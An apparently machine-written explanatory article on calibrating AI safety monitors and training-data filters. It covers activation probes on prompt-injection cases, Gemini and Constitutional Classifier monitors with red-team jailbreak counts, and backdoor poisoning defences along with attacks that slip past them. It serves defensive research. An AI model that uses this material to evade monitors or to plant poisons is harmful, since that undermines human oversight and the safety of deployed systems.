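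With AgentDojo's 100 signal-free cases, the method sets the cutoff for a 5 percent limit at the second-highest score, so only 1 case lies above it instead of 5. For a 10 percent limit, it sets the cutoff at the fifth-highest score, so only 4 cases lie above it instead of 10. These stricter cutoffs reduce false positives but also lower recall somewhat. On refusals, the activation probe with an ordinary 10 percent cutoff had a recall of 81.3 percent and a false positive rate of 11.4 percent on new requests. With the stricter cutoff, recall was 77.8 percent and the false positive rate was 8.7 percent.

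The guarantee covers only bad luck in drawing the reference set, not a change in the traffic.

### What happened on new cases

Gao fixed each threshold before testing the monitors on new data.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False positive rate, 5% limit | Recall, 5% limit | False positive rate, 10% limit | Recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
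| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text only | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.92 (single attempts) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |

On AgentDojo, the three main monitors had false positive rates of 18.7 to 20.0 percent at thresholds meant to keep the rates below 10 percent. Gao kept the agent, the code and the type of attack the same, but the users' tasks were new. The activation probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the reference set, it would have raised about 4 on average, with a less than 1 in 500 chance of 14 or more.

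The monitor with the highest AUROC on AgentDojo did worst at the 5 percent limit. It averaged the agent's activations over the whole request and reached an AUROC of 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. An uninformative score would have flagged about one. This can happen because the AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, while a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring safe ones. If 8 percent of safe attempts outscore every unsafe attempt and the other 92 percent score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.92, but the recall is zero at any threshold with a false positive rate below 8 percent. Taking the maximum over a case's safe attempts makes the problem worse, because one high score raises the whole case's score.

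Some developers therefore measure only the part of the curve they would use. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare classifiers only at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent and give the low rates extra weight.

The AgentDojo results are imprecise. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases but got 38, and catching none of the 38 is compatible with a true recall of up to about 9 percent. Recall also depended heavily on the number of attempts. When Gao recalibrated with a single attempt per case, the text monitor's recall at the 10 percent limit ranged from 5 to 94 percent, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. The evidence that the probe exceeded the 10 percent limit is stronger, since the 95 percent confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from 10.6 to 29.3 percent.

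A low average false positive rate can also hide a high rate on some tasks. At the 5 percent limit, the text monitor's false positive rate was 2.7 percent overall but 14.3 percent on tasks that used the messaging app Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred. Gao had too few cases per app to set a reliable threshold for each one.

### Zero alarms from a monitor without a threshold

ST-WebAgentBench supplied only 23 signal-free task templates for calibration. If Gao had used their highest score as the cutoff, the chance of an actual false positive rate above 10 percent would have been 0.9^23, or 8.9 percent. The chance of a rate above 5 percent would have been 31 percent. Both chances exceed the 5 percent risk that the method allows, so the method set no threshold, which Gao calls abstaining. In the code, the threshold becomes infinite, so no score can exceed it.

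The monitor raised no false alarms in the test, which satisfies both limits, but only because it could not raise an alarm on anything. Its recall was also zero. By contrast, the AgentDojo probe that raised no false alarms at the 5 percent limit had a finite threshold that any of the 75 safe cases could have crossed, so its result is evidence that its true false alarm rate is below about 5 percent. A report should therefore list abstentions separately from measured zeros.

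The shortage of signal-free templates is easy to miss because agents produce so much data. The test runs on ST-WebAgentBench contained 2,237 scored browser actions but only 28 signal-free templates. An analyst who treated each action as an independent case could have computed a 95th percentile without noticing the problem. To set a threshold properly, Gao would have needed 6 more signal-free templates for the 10 percent limit and 36 more for the 5 percent limit. Collecting them might be worthwhile given the activation probe's AUROC of 0.874, but more calibration data would not ensure useful recall.

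### Where activations helped

Activations clearly improved detection in two of the four settings. On high-stakes inputs, adding them to the text monitor raised recall at the 5 percent limit from 37.8 to 64.2 percent, a gain of 26.5 percentage points with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 43. At the 10 percent limit, the gain was 7.6 points, which could be due to chance. On refusals, the gains were 10.6 points at the 5 percent limit and 4.1 at the 10 percent limit, and neither is likely to be due to chance. Of the 969 test requests for refusals, 207 had also appeared in the training data. Without them, the gains were still 8.3 and 3.4 points.

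The importance of these gains depends on the strength of the text monitor. For high-stakes inputs, the monitor used only the words in the input, so it was easy to beat. For refusals, it also used three forecasts from Qwen-14B, a larger language model. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so an ideal monitor with the same text could do at least as well without the activations. The gains show that a probe can make the information easier to use, but they are not evidence of intentions that the text does not contain.

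Even with activations, no monitor reached 80 percent recall at both limits, the standard Gao had set in advance. An operator who can check alarms easily might accept lower recall.

Training a probe for the range of false positive rates that matters may help. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to separate cases at false positive rates below 10 percent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10 percent limit rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5 percent limit lowered recall from 71.9 to 57.4 percent.

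### The Gemini probes and long inputs

Google has deployed activation probes to detect cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data, rather than setting it at a percentile. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, and missed attacks have a weight of 5. False alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity have a weight of only 2, because they consider occasional mistakes on these questions acceptable.

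Flagging another 1 percent of ordinary prompts therefore costs as much as missing another 10 percent of attacks. The rule treats a useless score very differently from a percentile threshold. If a score flags the same share a of ordinary prompts and attacks, the weighted cost is

50a + 5(1 − a) = 5 + 45a,

which is lowest when a is zero. Apart from chance effects in a finite sample, the rule would set the threshold so high that a useless score flagged nothing.

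The weights reflect a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, and the results depend on them. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. For the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, raising this weight to 5 increased false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.2 to 0.7 percent and reduced the share of short attacks missed from 16.7 to 8.6 percent.

The threshold still comes from validation data, which may not resemble live traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code. The results depended on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens.

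| Classifier | How it combines tokens | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | Weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, scored by maximum | Highest token scores | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | Weighted average | 1.2% | 1.3% |
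| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | Reads the whole prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful request, just as it dilutes a short lie in a long response. Taking the maximum instead lets false alarms accumulate as the prompt gets longer, as they do over Gao's repeated attempts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1 percent chance of raising an alarm, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance. The selected probe takes the maximum over short windows instead of single tokens, so a brief harmful passage can still stand out, but one stray token is less likely to trigger an alarm.

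The attention probe missed nearly 9 in 10 long attacks. But it flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts in the test, so it would have looked excellent to an operator who saw only its alerts.

### Refusal rates in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published flag rates from live traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, monitors that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The simplest ones had thresholds that flagged 0.1 percent of WildChat. On production traffic, a version with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs refused 0.073 percent of queries, and one with a single classifier for the whole exchange refused 0.038 percent.

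These rates are below the nominal 0.1 percent. The monitors in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* were also calibrated on WildChat, but they exceeded their nominal rate on another collection of chats. The alert rate on new traffic can therefore be higher or lower than the nominal rate, and an operator has to measure it to find out which.

The newest version works in two stages. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange, and if the score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier also scores it. The system's decision is then based on a weighted average of the two scores. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring production traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent. Anthropic had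 reported 0.38 percent for its original system in 2025.

In a million queries, this means about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. More than 99 percent of escalated queries would still be answered, so a high escalation rate uses more computation but hardly affects users.

### What a low flag rate can show

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent limits the harm to legitimate users. Even if every refusal were a mistake, the system would wrongly refuse only about 1 query in 2,000. This limit holds for any number of attackers, as long as most queries are harmless. The harmful queries the system catches also make up at most 0.05 percent of traffic.

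It doesn't show how many harmful queries get through. The table gives four hypothetical situations, each with 500 refusals per million queries.

| Situation | Harmful queries | Caught | Missed | Harmless queries refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| Rare misuse, good monitor | 400 | 380 | 20 | 120 | 76% |
| Common misuse, poor monitor | 10,000 | 300 | 9,700 | 200 | 60% |
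| Common misuse, useless score | 10,000 | 5 | 9,995 | 495 | 1% |

Reviewing a sample of the refusals would reveal a monitor's precision, but this would not distinguish the good monitor from the poor one. Their precision is similar, although the poor one misses 97 percent of harmful queries. A company also needs to estimate recall, either by sampling the queries that the monitor let through or by testing it with known attacks.

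Anthropic paid people to attack the system, and they made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and they found one. The version with separate input and output classifiers had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, but would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance, so the comparison is encouraging but not conclusive. It is still much better evidence about recall than the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, which a company could also achieve by raising the threshold.

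The average can also hide large differences between users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1 percent of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, the system would refuse 5 percent of these queries at an overall rate of only 0.05 percent. A user's chance of being refused at least once also grows with each query. A person who sends 1,000 queries a year, each with an independent 0.05 percent chance of refusal, has a 39 percent chance of at least one refusal that year.

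### Sending the most uncertain cases to a larger model

A monitor can also use a percentile to select cases for a check that takes more computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad response could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Gao's high-stakes setting comes from this work. The best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets unlike its training data, but it caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The best language model monitor caught 55 percent and used about a million times as much computation.

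Training on labelled examples from the target setting narrowed the gap. In a summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 such examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

McKenzie and colleagues then combined the probe with larger monitors:

1. The probe scores every case, and the system ranks the cases by score.
2. The system selects the k percent of cases closest to the median. If k is 10, these are the cases between the 45th and 55th percentiles.
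3. A language model scores the selected cases, and the system averages its score with the probe's.
4. All other cases keep the probe's score.

In the tests, when a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model checked only the 40 percent of cases nearest the median, the combination performed as well as that model did when it checked every case. Adding a 1-billion-parameter model also improved the results, even though that model alone was worse than the probe. The probe and the smaller model presumably made different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancelled some of those mistakes.

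The number of cases sent to the larger model is fixed by design, so a steady rate of escalation is not evidence that difficult cases keep arriving.

The choice of the median also depends on the test data, in which half the cases were high-stakes. A good probe then ranks most high-stakes cases in the upper half and most others in the lower half, so the doubtful ones lie near the middle. If only 100 of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes, the doubtful cases are near the 99th percentile, but with k at 10 the system still selects the 1,000 conversations around the 50th. Nearly all the conversations sent to the larger model would then be plainly low-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend selecting cases around the median in deployment, where a high-stakes label would lead to further checks instead of being the final result.

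Google's and Anthropic's two-stage systems use fixed score thresholds instead. The Gemini system accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high and sends the rest, about 8 percent of cases in one configuration, to a language model. Anthropic's system escalates everything above a single threshold. The share of escalated cases, and the compute they use, can then rise or fall with the traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that compute using only harmless inputs, because they assume harmful ones are a negligible share of traffic. An attack that scores low at the first stage never reaches the stronger second stage, as they also warn, and so doesn't raise the escalation rate.

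## Filters that remove a set share of the training data

Companies train AI models on text and images from websites, contractors and public datasets, and they can't check every example. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in this data to change what the model learns. The goal is often a backdoor, which makes the model give the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark on an image, and behave normally otherwise. A defender can score the training examples by how suspicious they look and delete the highest-scoring ones before training. But the defender has to decide how many to delete without knowing how many are poisoned, or whether any are.

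Suppose the defender deletes the 5,000 highest-scoring examples out of 100,000. If 300 are poisoned, at least 4,700 of the deleted examples are clean, however good the score is. If 20,000 are poisoned, at least 15,000 of them remain in the training data. If none are poisoned, all 5,000 deleted examples are clean. The log records 5,000 deletions in all three cases. People seldom look again at deleted training data, so these mistakes are less likely to be caught than a monitor's false alarms, which go to a reviewer who may notice them.

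### Spectral signatures

An early defence against backdoors came from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images with 5,000 for each of ten labels. In one attack they added pictures of planes with a single altered pixel and labelled them "bird", so that a network would learn to treat the pixel as a sign of a bird. Their defence has five steps:

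1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisons.
2. For each label, record the network's internal representation of every image and subtract the label's average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores from every label, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisons, and train a new network on the rest.

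The method works because the network's heavy reliance on the trigger separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. In the main tests, with 500 poisons under one label, the defence left at most 7 of them in the data. The trigger then caused errors in the new networks about as rarely as in networks trained on clean data.

The defender has to supply the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method deletes the same number of images from all ten labels even if only one is poisoned. With a maximum of 500, it deletes 750 images per label, or 7,500 in total, which is 15 percent of the dataset. At least 7,000 of the deleted images are clean if there are 500 poisoned images, and all of them are clean if there are none. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92 and 93 percent in the main tests, so the deletions did little harm there.

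Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works if the average poisoned representation is at least √(6/p) standard deviations from the average clean one, where p is the share of a label's images that are poisoned. That is 7.7 standard deviations when 10 percent are poisoned and 24.5 when 1 percent are. The guarantee therefore requires the most separation when poisons are rare, which is also when deleting a fixed share of the images discards the most clean ones.

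An attacker can also make poisons that don't stand out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on such an attack, with 100 poisons among several hundred images of one category. The default threshold, the 85th percentile, selected 135 images. In most of the tests, none of the 135 was a poison, although 135 images chosen at random would have included about 15. The test even favoured the defence by specifying which category was poisoned.

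### Co-teaching

Labels can also be wrong by accident. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first and memorise wrong labels later. Early in training, an example is therefore more likely to be mislabelled if it has a high loss, meaning that the network's prediction fits its label badly.

The method trains two networks side by side. In each batch of 128 examples, each network picks out the examples with the lowest loss, and the other network learns from those. Because the two networks make different mistakes, each can filter out some of the other's. The share that they skip in epoch T, the T-th pass through the data, is

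share skipped = τ × min(T / 10, 1).

In co-teaching, the share of training data removed rises to τ over the first ten epochs and then stays there. Han and colleagues set τ to the true share of wrong labels, which they knew because they had corrupted the labels themselves. With half the labels in CIFAR-10 subject to random replacement, co-teaching raised test accuracy from 49 to 74 percent.

If τ is 0.2 and every label is correct, each network still skips about 25 of the 128 examples in every batch after the tenth epoch. It skips the examples the network fits worst, which on clean data would be unusual or difficult cases rather than mislabeled ones. A skipped example can return in a later epoch.

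The value of τ that gives the highest accuracy is not a reliable estimate of the share of labels that are wrong. Han and colleagues corrupted 45 percent of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 87.6 percent when τ matched that rate, 97.9 percent when τ was 1.25 times that rate, and 69.5 percent when it was 1.5 times that rate. At the most accurate of these settings, the networks skipped 56 percent of each batch, including at least a fifth of the correctly labelled examples. An analyst who tuned τ for accuracy and read it as the share of wrong labels would have overestimated that share. Reading an outlier detector's contamination setting as the share of outliers is a similar mistake.

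Fixed shares are still used, sometimes for good reasons. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) study how to keep a language model from learning a dangerous subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content, and they remove the highest-ranked ones until they have removed 20 percent of the text. They chose 20 percent based on how much text they were willing to give up, not on an estimate of how much was medical. The trained models became clearly worse at medical questions and hardly changed on general ones, which is evidence that the ranking works.

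### How TraceGuard chooses its cutoff

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to filter collections of images paired with text without presetting the share to remove. They assume that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if many of them push it in the same direction, so these examples should share some pattern even when each one looks innocent. For example, an attacker may attach the same phrase to many unrelated pictures.

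TraceGuard measures such patterns with six features, which it computes from existing image and text encoders without training the model under threat. Two of them check whether examples with similar images also have similar texts, and the reverse. Two more measure other mismatches between an example's neighbours among the images and its neighbours among the texts. The last two measure how common an example's phrases are and whether deleting one phrase would make its text fit the image's neighbours better. The filter then works as follows:

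1. It combines the six features into five rankings of the whole collection, from most to least suspicious.
2. It counts, for each example, how many of the five rankings place it in their top 10 percent. The count runs from 0 to 5.
3. It picks one ranking as the base, preferring one whose top examples have high counts.
4. It tries 11 cutoffs on the base ranking, from the top 1 percent to the top 70 percent. For each, it calculates the contrast, which is the average count above the cutoff minus the average count below it.
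5. It discards cutoffs with a contrast under 1. Among the rest, it chooses the one with the highest value of share × (contrast − 2). If no cutoff qualifies, it takes the smallest share, 1 percent.
6. It looks for a better set, made up of examples that share rare phrases or that come before a sharp drop in one of the features. If such a set has a contrast of at least 1, the filter removes the one with the highest contrast. Otherwise it removes the set from step 5.

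Suppose the contrast is 3.5 for the top 5 percent, 3.0 for the top 10 percent and 2.2 for the top 20 percent. The formula gives 0.075, 0.10 and 0.04, so the filter starts with the top 10 percent.

The share can now change with the data, but it can't be zero, because the smallest cutoff still selects 1 percent. The test in step 5 is also weak. Each of the five rankings adds 1 to the count of 10 percent of the examples, so the average count is 0.5 in every collection, clean or poisoned. Only the way the counts cluster can be informative, and some clustering is built in because the base ranking contributes to the counts. If the five rankings were unrelated, examples in the top 10 percent of the base ranking would average 1.4, with 1 from that ranking and 0.4 from the other four, while the remaining examples would average 0.4. The contrast would be 1, exactly the minimum. The real rankings share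 features, so they will tend to agree more than unrelated rankings would, even on clean data.

### What the filter catches

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attacks. On average it removed 98.4 percent of the poisons and 5.4 percent of the clean examples. The best of the three other filters removed 46.9 percent of the poisons and 23.0 percent of the clean examples. When models were trained on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

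Removing most of the poisons did not always stop an attack. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91 percent of the poisons, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1 to 94.0 percent. In a separate check, Li and colleagues used the true labels to remove only the poisons the filter had found, and the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time. When they removed all the poisons, it succeeded 1.6 percent of the time.

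Replacing the adaptive cutoff with a fixed removal of 5 percent on five of the attacks left success rates of 59 to 100 percent, compared with at most 3.2 percent for the full method. On two of these attacks, BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the full method also removed 5.0 percent. The fixed rule left success rates of 85 and 74 percent there because it removed different examples, so these two results don't show that the share has to adapt. The full method's advantage on these two attacks came mostly from step 6, the search for a better set. On MP-Nav, this search raised recall from 5 to 100 percent and cut the share of clean examples removed from 20.1 to 4.4 percent.

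The amount of data removed matters when there are many poisoned samples. In a version of BadCLIP++ that poisoned 20 percent of the data, removing 5 percent could eliminate at most a quarter of the poisoned samples, and the attack still succeeded 97.6 percent of the time. TraceGuard removed 20.07 percent of the data, including every poisoned sample, and the success rate fell to 4 percent.

Li and colleagues also tested TraceGuard on BadCLIP++ with scarcer poisons, at four rates between zero and 5 percent. It removed 10 percent of the data each time but caught no poisons. A low poison rate can't be the whole explanation, since the filter had caught every BadCLIP++ poison in the main test, where the published figures imply a rate of about 0.3 percent. For the later test, the researchers had assembled new samples of clean and poisoned examples, and the features apparently no longer separated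 them.

TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poisons with one encoder but only 1 percent with another. It removed about 5 percent of the data both times, so a defender who saw only the amount removed would not have noticed that the filter had failed with the second encoder.

### Tests on clean data

The simplest way to learn what a filter removes when there is no attack is to run it on clean data. Li and colleagues did this with three collections of captioned images, and with an equal mixture of examples from these three and a fourth source, CIRR. The three collections include CC3M, which takes its captions from web pages, and COCO, which consists of photographs that people captioned for research.

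| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed when part of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| COCO, training images | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO, validation images | 5.01% | 5.73% |
| CIRR | not tested | 25.77% |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.00% |

Every removal here is a false positive because the data is clean. The totals are all far above the 1 percent that the filter removes when it finds no better cutoff, so it didn't use that fallback. The totals of 5, 10 and 20 percent match cutoffs on the filter's list, which suggests that those cutoffs passed the contrast test anyway.

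TraceGuard removed 5.00 percent of clean CC3M and, in the main test, 5.00 percent of a CC3M sample that contained the BadCLIP++ attack. The amount removed therefore did not show which collection was poisoned.

The filter ranks examples against the rest of the collection, so an example's score depends on what else the defender has gathered. CC3M lost 5 percent of its examples when filtered alone but 41 percent when filtered in the mixture, where it accounted for about half of everything removed. A company that filtered such a mixture would keep much less web text than it had planned, and a report of "20 percent removed" would not show the imbalance. Li and colleagues warn that unequal removal can change the make-up of the data, and that removing an example doesn't prove its contributor had bad intent.

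Agreement among features didn't prevent these errors. In clean CC3M, the filter removed 43 percent of the examples that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least three of the six features. Real collections contain groups of unusual examples that resemble each other, and a rule that detects shared patterns will flag them.

### Three ways to turn scores into deletions

Defenders using the same scores can still distribute the deletions differently. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, compare three deletion rules on CIFAR-10. Their attack, FLIP, changes the labels of 1,500 of the 50,000 training images but leaves the images themselves unaltered. A network trained on this data labels 99.7 percent of trucks with the trigger as "deer".

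| Rule | What the defender fixes | Deletions if all labels are correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score cutoff | A score | Any number, including none | The score must mean the same thing in every dataset |
| Top N | A number for the whole dataset | N | Scores must be comparable between classes |
| Top share per class | A share of each class | The same share of every class | Clean classes lose as much as poisoned ones |

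One score with a natural cutoff is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that carry a different label. A cutoff at 0.5 deletes an image if most of its neighbours have a different label. The number of deletions can then rise and fall with the number of wrong labels, though it would probably not reach zero on clean data. A classifier that predicts CIFAR-10 labels from such neighbours, using the same encoder, is right 96.3 percent of the time, so a few percent of correctly labelled images are probably surrounded by images from another class.

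A mistake by Dey and Islam revealed the danger of the top-N rule. They first ran SPECTRE, a later relative of spectral signatures, with a single cut of 2,728 images across the whole dataset. This version of the attack makes the network take dogs for cats, and 1,499 of the 1,500 poisoned images had the same label. But 2,372 of the 2,728 deleted images came from other classes, and SPECTRE caught only 23.3 percent of the poisoned images.

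About 350 of the 356 images SPECTRE deleted from the poisoned class were poisons, so nearly every deletion there was correct. SPECTRE calculates its scores separately for each class, and scores happened to run higher in some clean classes, so it deleted images from those classes instead. When Dey and Islam made all 2,728 deletions inside the poisoned class, recall rose to 80.5 percent. They withdrew the earlier comparison because it had made SPECTRE look much weaker than it is.

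A real defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the alternative is to delete the same share of every class. On the truck and deer attack, SPECTRE deleted 20 percent of each class, and the attack's success rate fell to about 1 percent. Of the 10,000 deleted images, 8,555 were clean. There were only 1,500 poisoned images, so this rule had to delete at least 8,500 clean ones. SPECTRE's ranking errors added only 55, so a defender who wants to lose substantially fewer clean images has to change the rule.

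Dey and Islam did better with a different score, which compares each image with the average image of every class, using an encoder trained without the labels. Filtering with this score deleted 2,981 images from the whole dataset, left a success rate of 0.2 percent and gave a more accurate network. The advantage may be smaller elsewhere, because the encoder already represented this kind of image well and the tests covered only one dataset and one type of network.

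### Comparing a filter with random removal

A model may improve after filtering because the filter found bad examples, because the model trained on less data, or by luck. A matched random control helps separate these explanations. The researcher deletes the same number of examples at random, trains the same model on the rest and compares the results.

Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, ran this control on three collections of Russian text. One has forum posts labelled by emotion, RuCoLA has sentences labelled as acceptable or not, and TERRa has pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second. They looked for wrong labels with Confident Learning, which trains models on part of the data and flags an example in the rest when a model is confident enough in a different label. The method itself determines what share of examples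 to flag. The scores below are F1 averaged over the labels.

| Collection | Share removed | Filtered | Same number removed at random | Nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 3.75% | 0.9320 | 0.9325 | 0.9353 |
| RuCoLA | 18.38% | 0.6262 | 0.6096 | 0.6635 |
| TERRa | 35.47% | 0.6578 | 0.5230 | 0.6444 |

On the emotion data, the filter did no better than chance. The difference of 0.0005 corresponds to about 3 of the roughly 6,000 test examples. The 1,841 examples it removed may have included many wrong labels, but removing them did not measurably improve the model.

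On RuCoLA, the filter beat random removal by 0.0166, but the model still did worse than with no filtering. Comparing the filter only with random removal would have made it look useful. That comparison shows only that the flagged examples were less useful to the model than average ones, and they could still be worth keeping.

TERRa produced the largest gap, 0.1348, which splits into two parts:

filtered − random = (filtered − unfiltered) + (unfiltered − random)

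0.1348 = 0.0134 + 0.1214

Nine tenths of the gap comes from the drop in score after random removal. The filter itself raised the score by 0.0134, or about 4 of some 290 test examples. The score of 0.5230 after random removal is close to what guessing between two labels would give, so the model may have failed to learn in that run. Shevchenko and Bruches trained each model only once, and they caution against relying on the individual numbers. The result suggests that the filter kept examples that were needed for training, but it is weak evidence that filtering helps.

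The share of examples removed doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Shevchenko and Bruches take the 35 percent removed from TERRa as a sign that its labels are poor, although they allow that some of the flags may be mistakes. Nobody checked the flagged examples by hand. The unfiltered model scored only 0.64 on TERRa, so it probably got about a third of the test examples wrong. When a model is that weak, a method that flags its disagreements with the labels will flag many correct labels.

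A random control should also match the filter in other ways that could affect the result. On RuCoLA, 1,289 of the 1,567 flagged sentences had the rarer label, "unacceptable", whereas random removal would have taken most of its examples from the commoner one. The two models therefore trained on different mixes of labels as well as different examples. Removing the same number at random from each label would isolate the choice of examples. (Similar controls matter for filters on the samples a model learns from in reinforcement learning.)

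For TraceGuard, Li and colleagues ran the random-removal control three times and added a run with all the poisons, and nothing else, removed. On BadCLIP++, the attack succeeded 88.7 percent of the time with no filtering, 88.8 percent after random removal, 4.2 percent after TraceGuard and 5.6 percent with only the poisons removed. Randomly removing 5 percent of the data made no difference, and TraceGuard did as well as removing exactly the poisons, so its benefit must come from which examples it removed. On another attack, the success rate after random removal averaged 28 percent with a standard deviation of 22 points, so a single run could have given a very different result.

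The same approach can compare two filters. In the dog and cat attack, Dey and Islam deleted 2,728 images using Confident Learning and, separately, the same number using their own score. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.959 and 0.951, but the attack succeeded 67 percent of the time after filtering with Confident Learning and 26 percent with their score. Far fewer of the poisoned images were at the top of Confident Learning's ranking, which determined the deletions.

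Whether filtered text works better than unfiltered text can also depend on model size. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained language models on a sample of web text and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave better results than the unfiltered text however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text overtook all five after enough training. These filters remove low-quality text rather than poison, and Mohri and colleagues accept that someone could construct data that does real harm. But a filter that gives better results in every comparison on a small model may still remove text that a larger model would have learned from.

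## Gates in reinforcement learning and at answer time

A false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time, because the reviewer still decides what to do. A gate acts automatically whenever a score crosses its threshold. It might shrink a training update, drop a sampled answer or make a model try again. Any of these can change the result even when the score is noise, since smaller updates can steady training and a second try can succeed by luck. So if adding a gate improves results, that is weak evidence that its score detects anything. As with data filters, the useful comparison is with a random gate that fires equally often.

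### Percentile gradient clipping

At each training step, the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers it uses to adjust each of the network's parameters. The gradient's length is called its norm. One very long gradient can undo much of what a network has learned, so developers often clip gradients. If the norm exceeds a threshold, they scale the gradient down until its norm equals the threshold, keeping its direction.

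A gradient-clipping threshold that works for one network may be useless for another, because gradient norms depend on the loss function and the scale of the data. *AutoClip* (Seetharaman, Wichern and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets the threshold at a percentile of all the gradient norms since training began. It recommends the 10th percentile, which clips about 90 percent of updates.

Suppose training is stable and the gradient norms follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. No update is dangerous, but the 10th percentile is 0.936, so the rule shortens nine in ten updates, by about 7 percent on average. The share changes only if the norms drift. If they fall during training, the large early gradients keep the threshold high, so the rule clips less often.

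Seetharaman and colleagues tested the rule on networks that separate the voices of two people talking at once. The table gives the quality of the separated speech in decibels, where higher is better, for three of the five loss functions they tried.

| Percentile | Share clipped if norms are stable | Spectrogram loss | Waveform loss | Clustering loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no clipping) | 0% | 8.5 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
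| 90 | 10% | 8.7 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 90% | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| 0 | Nearly 100% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.7 |

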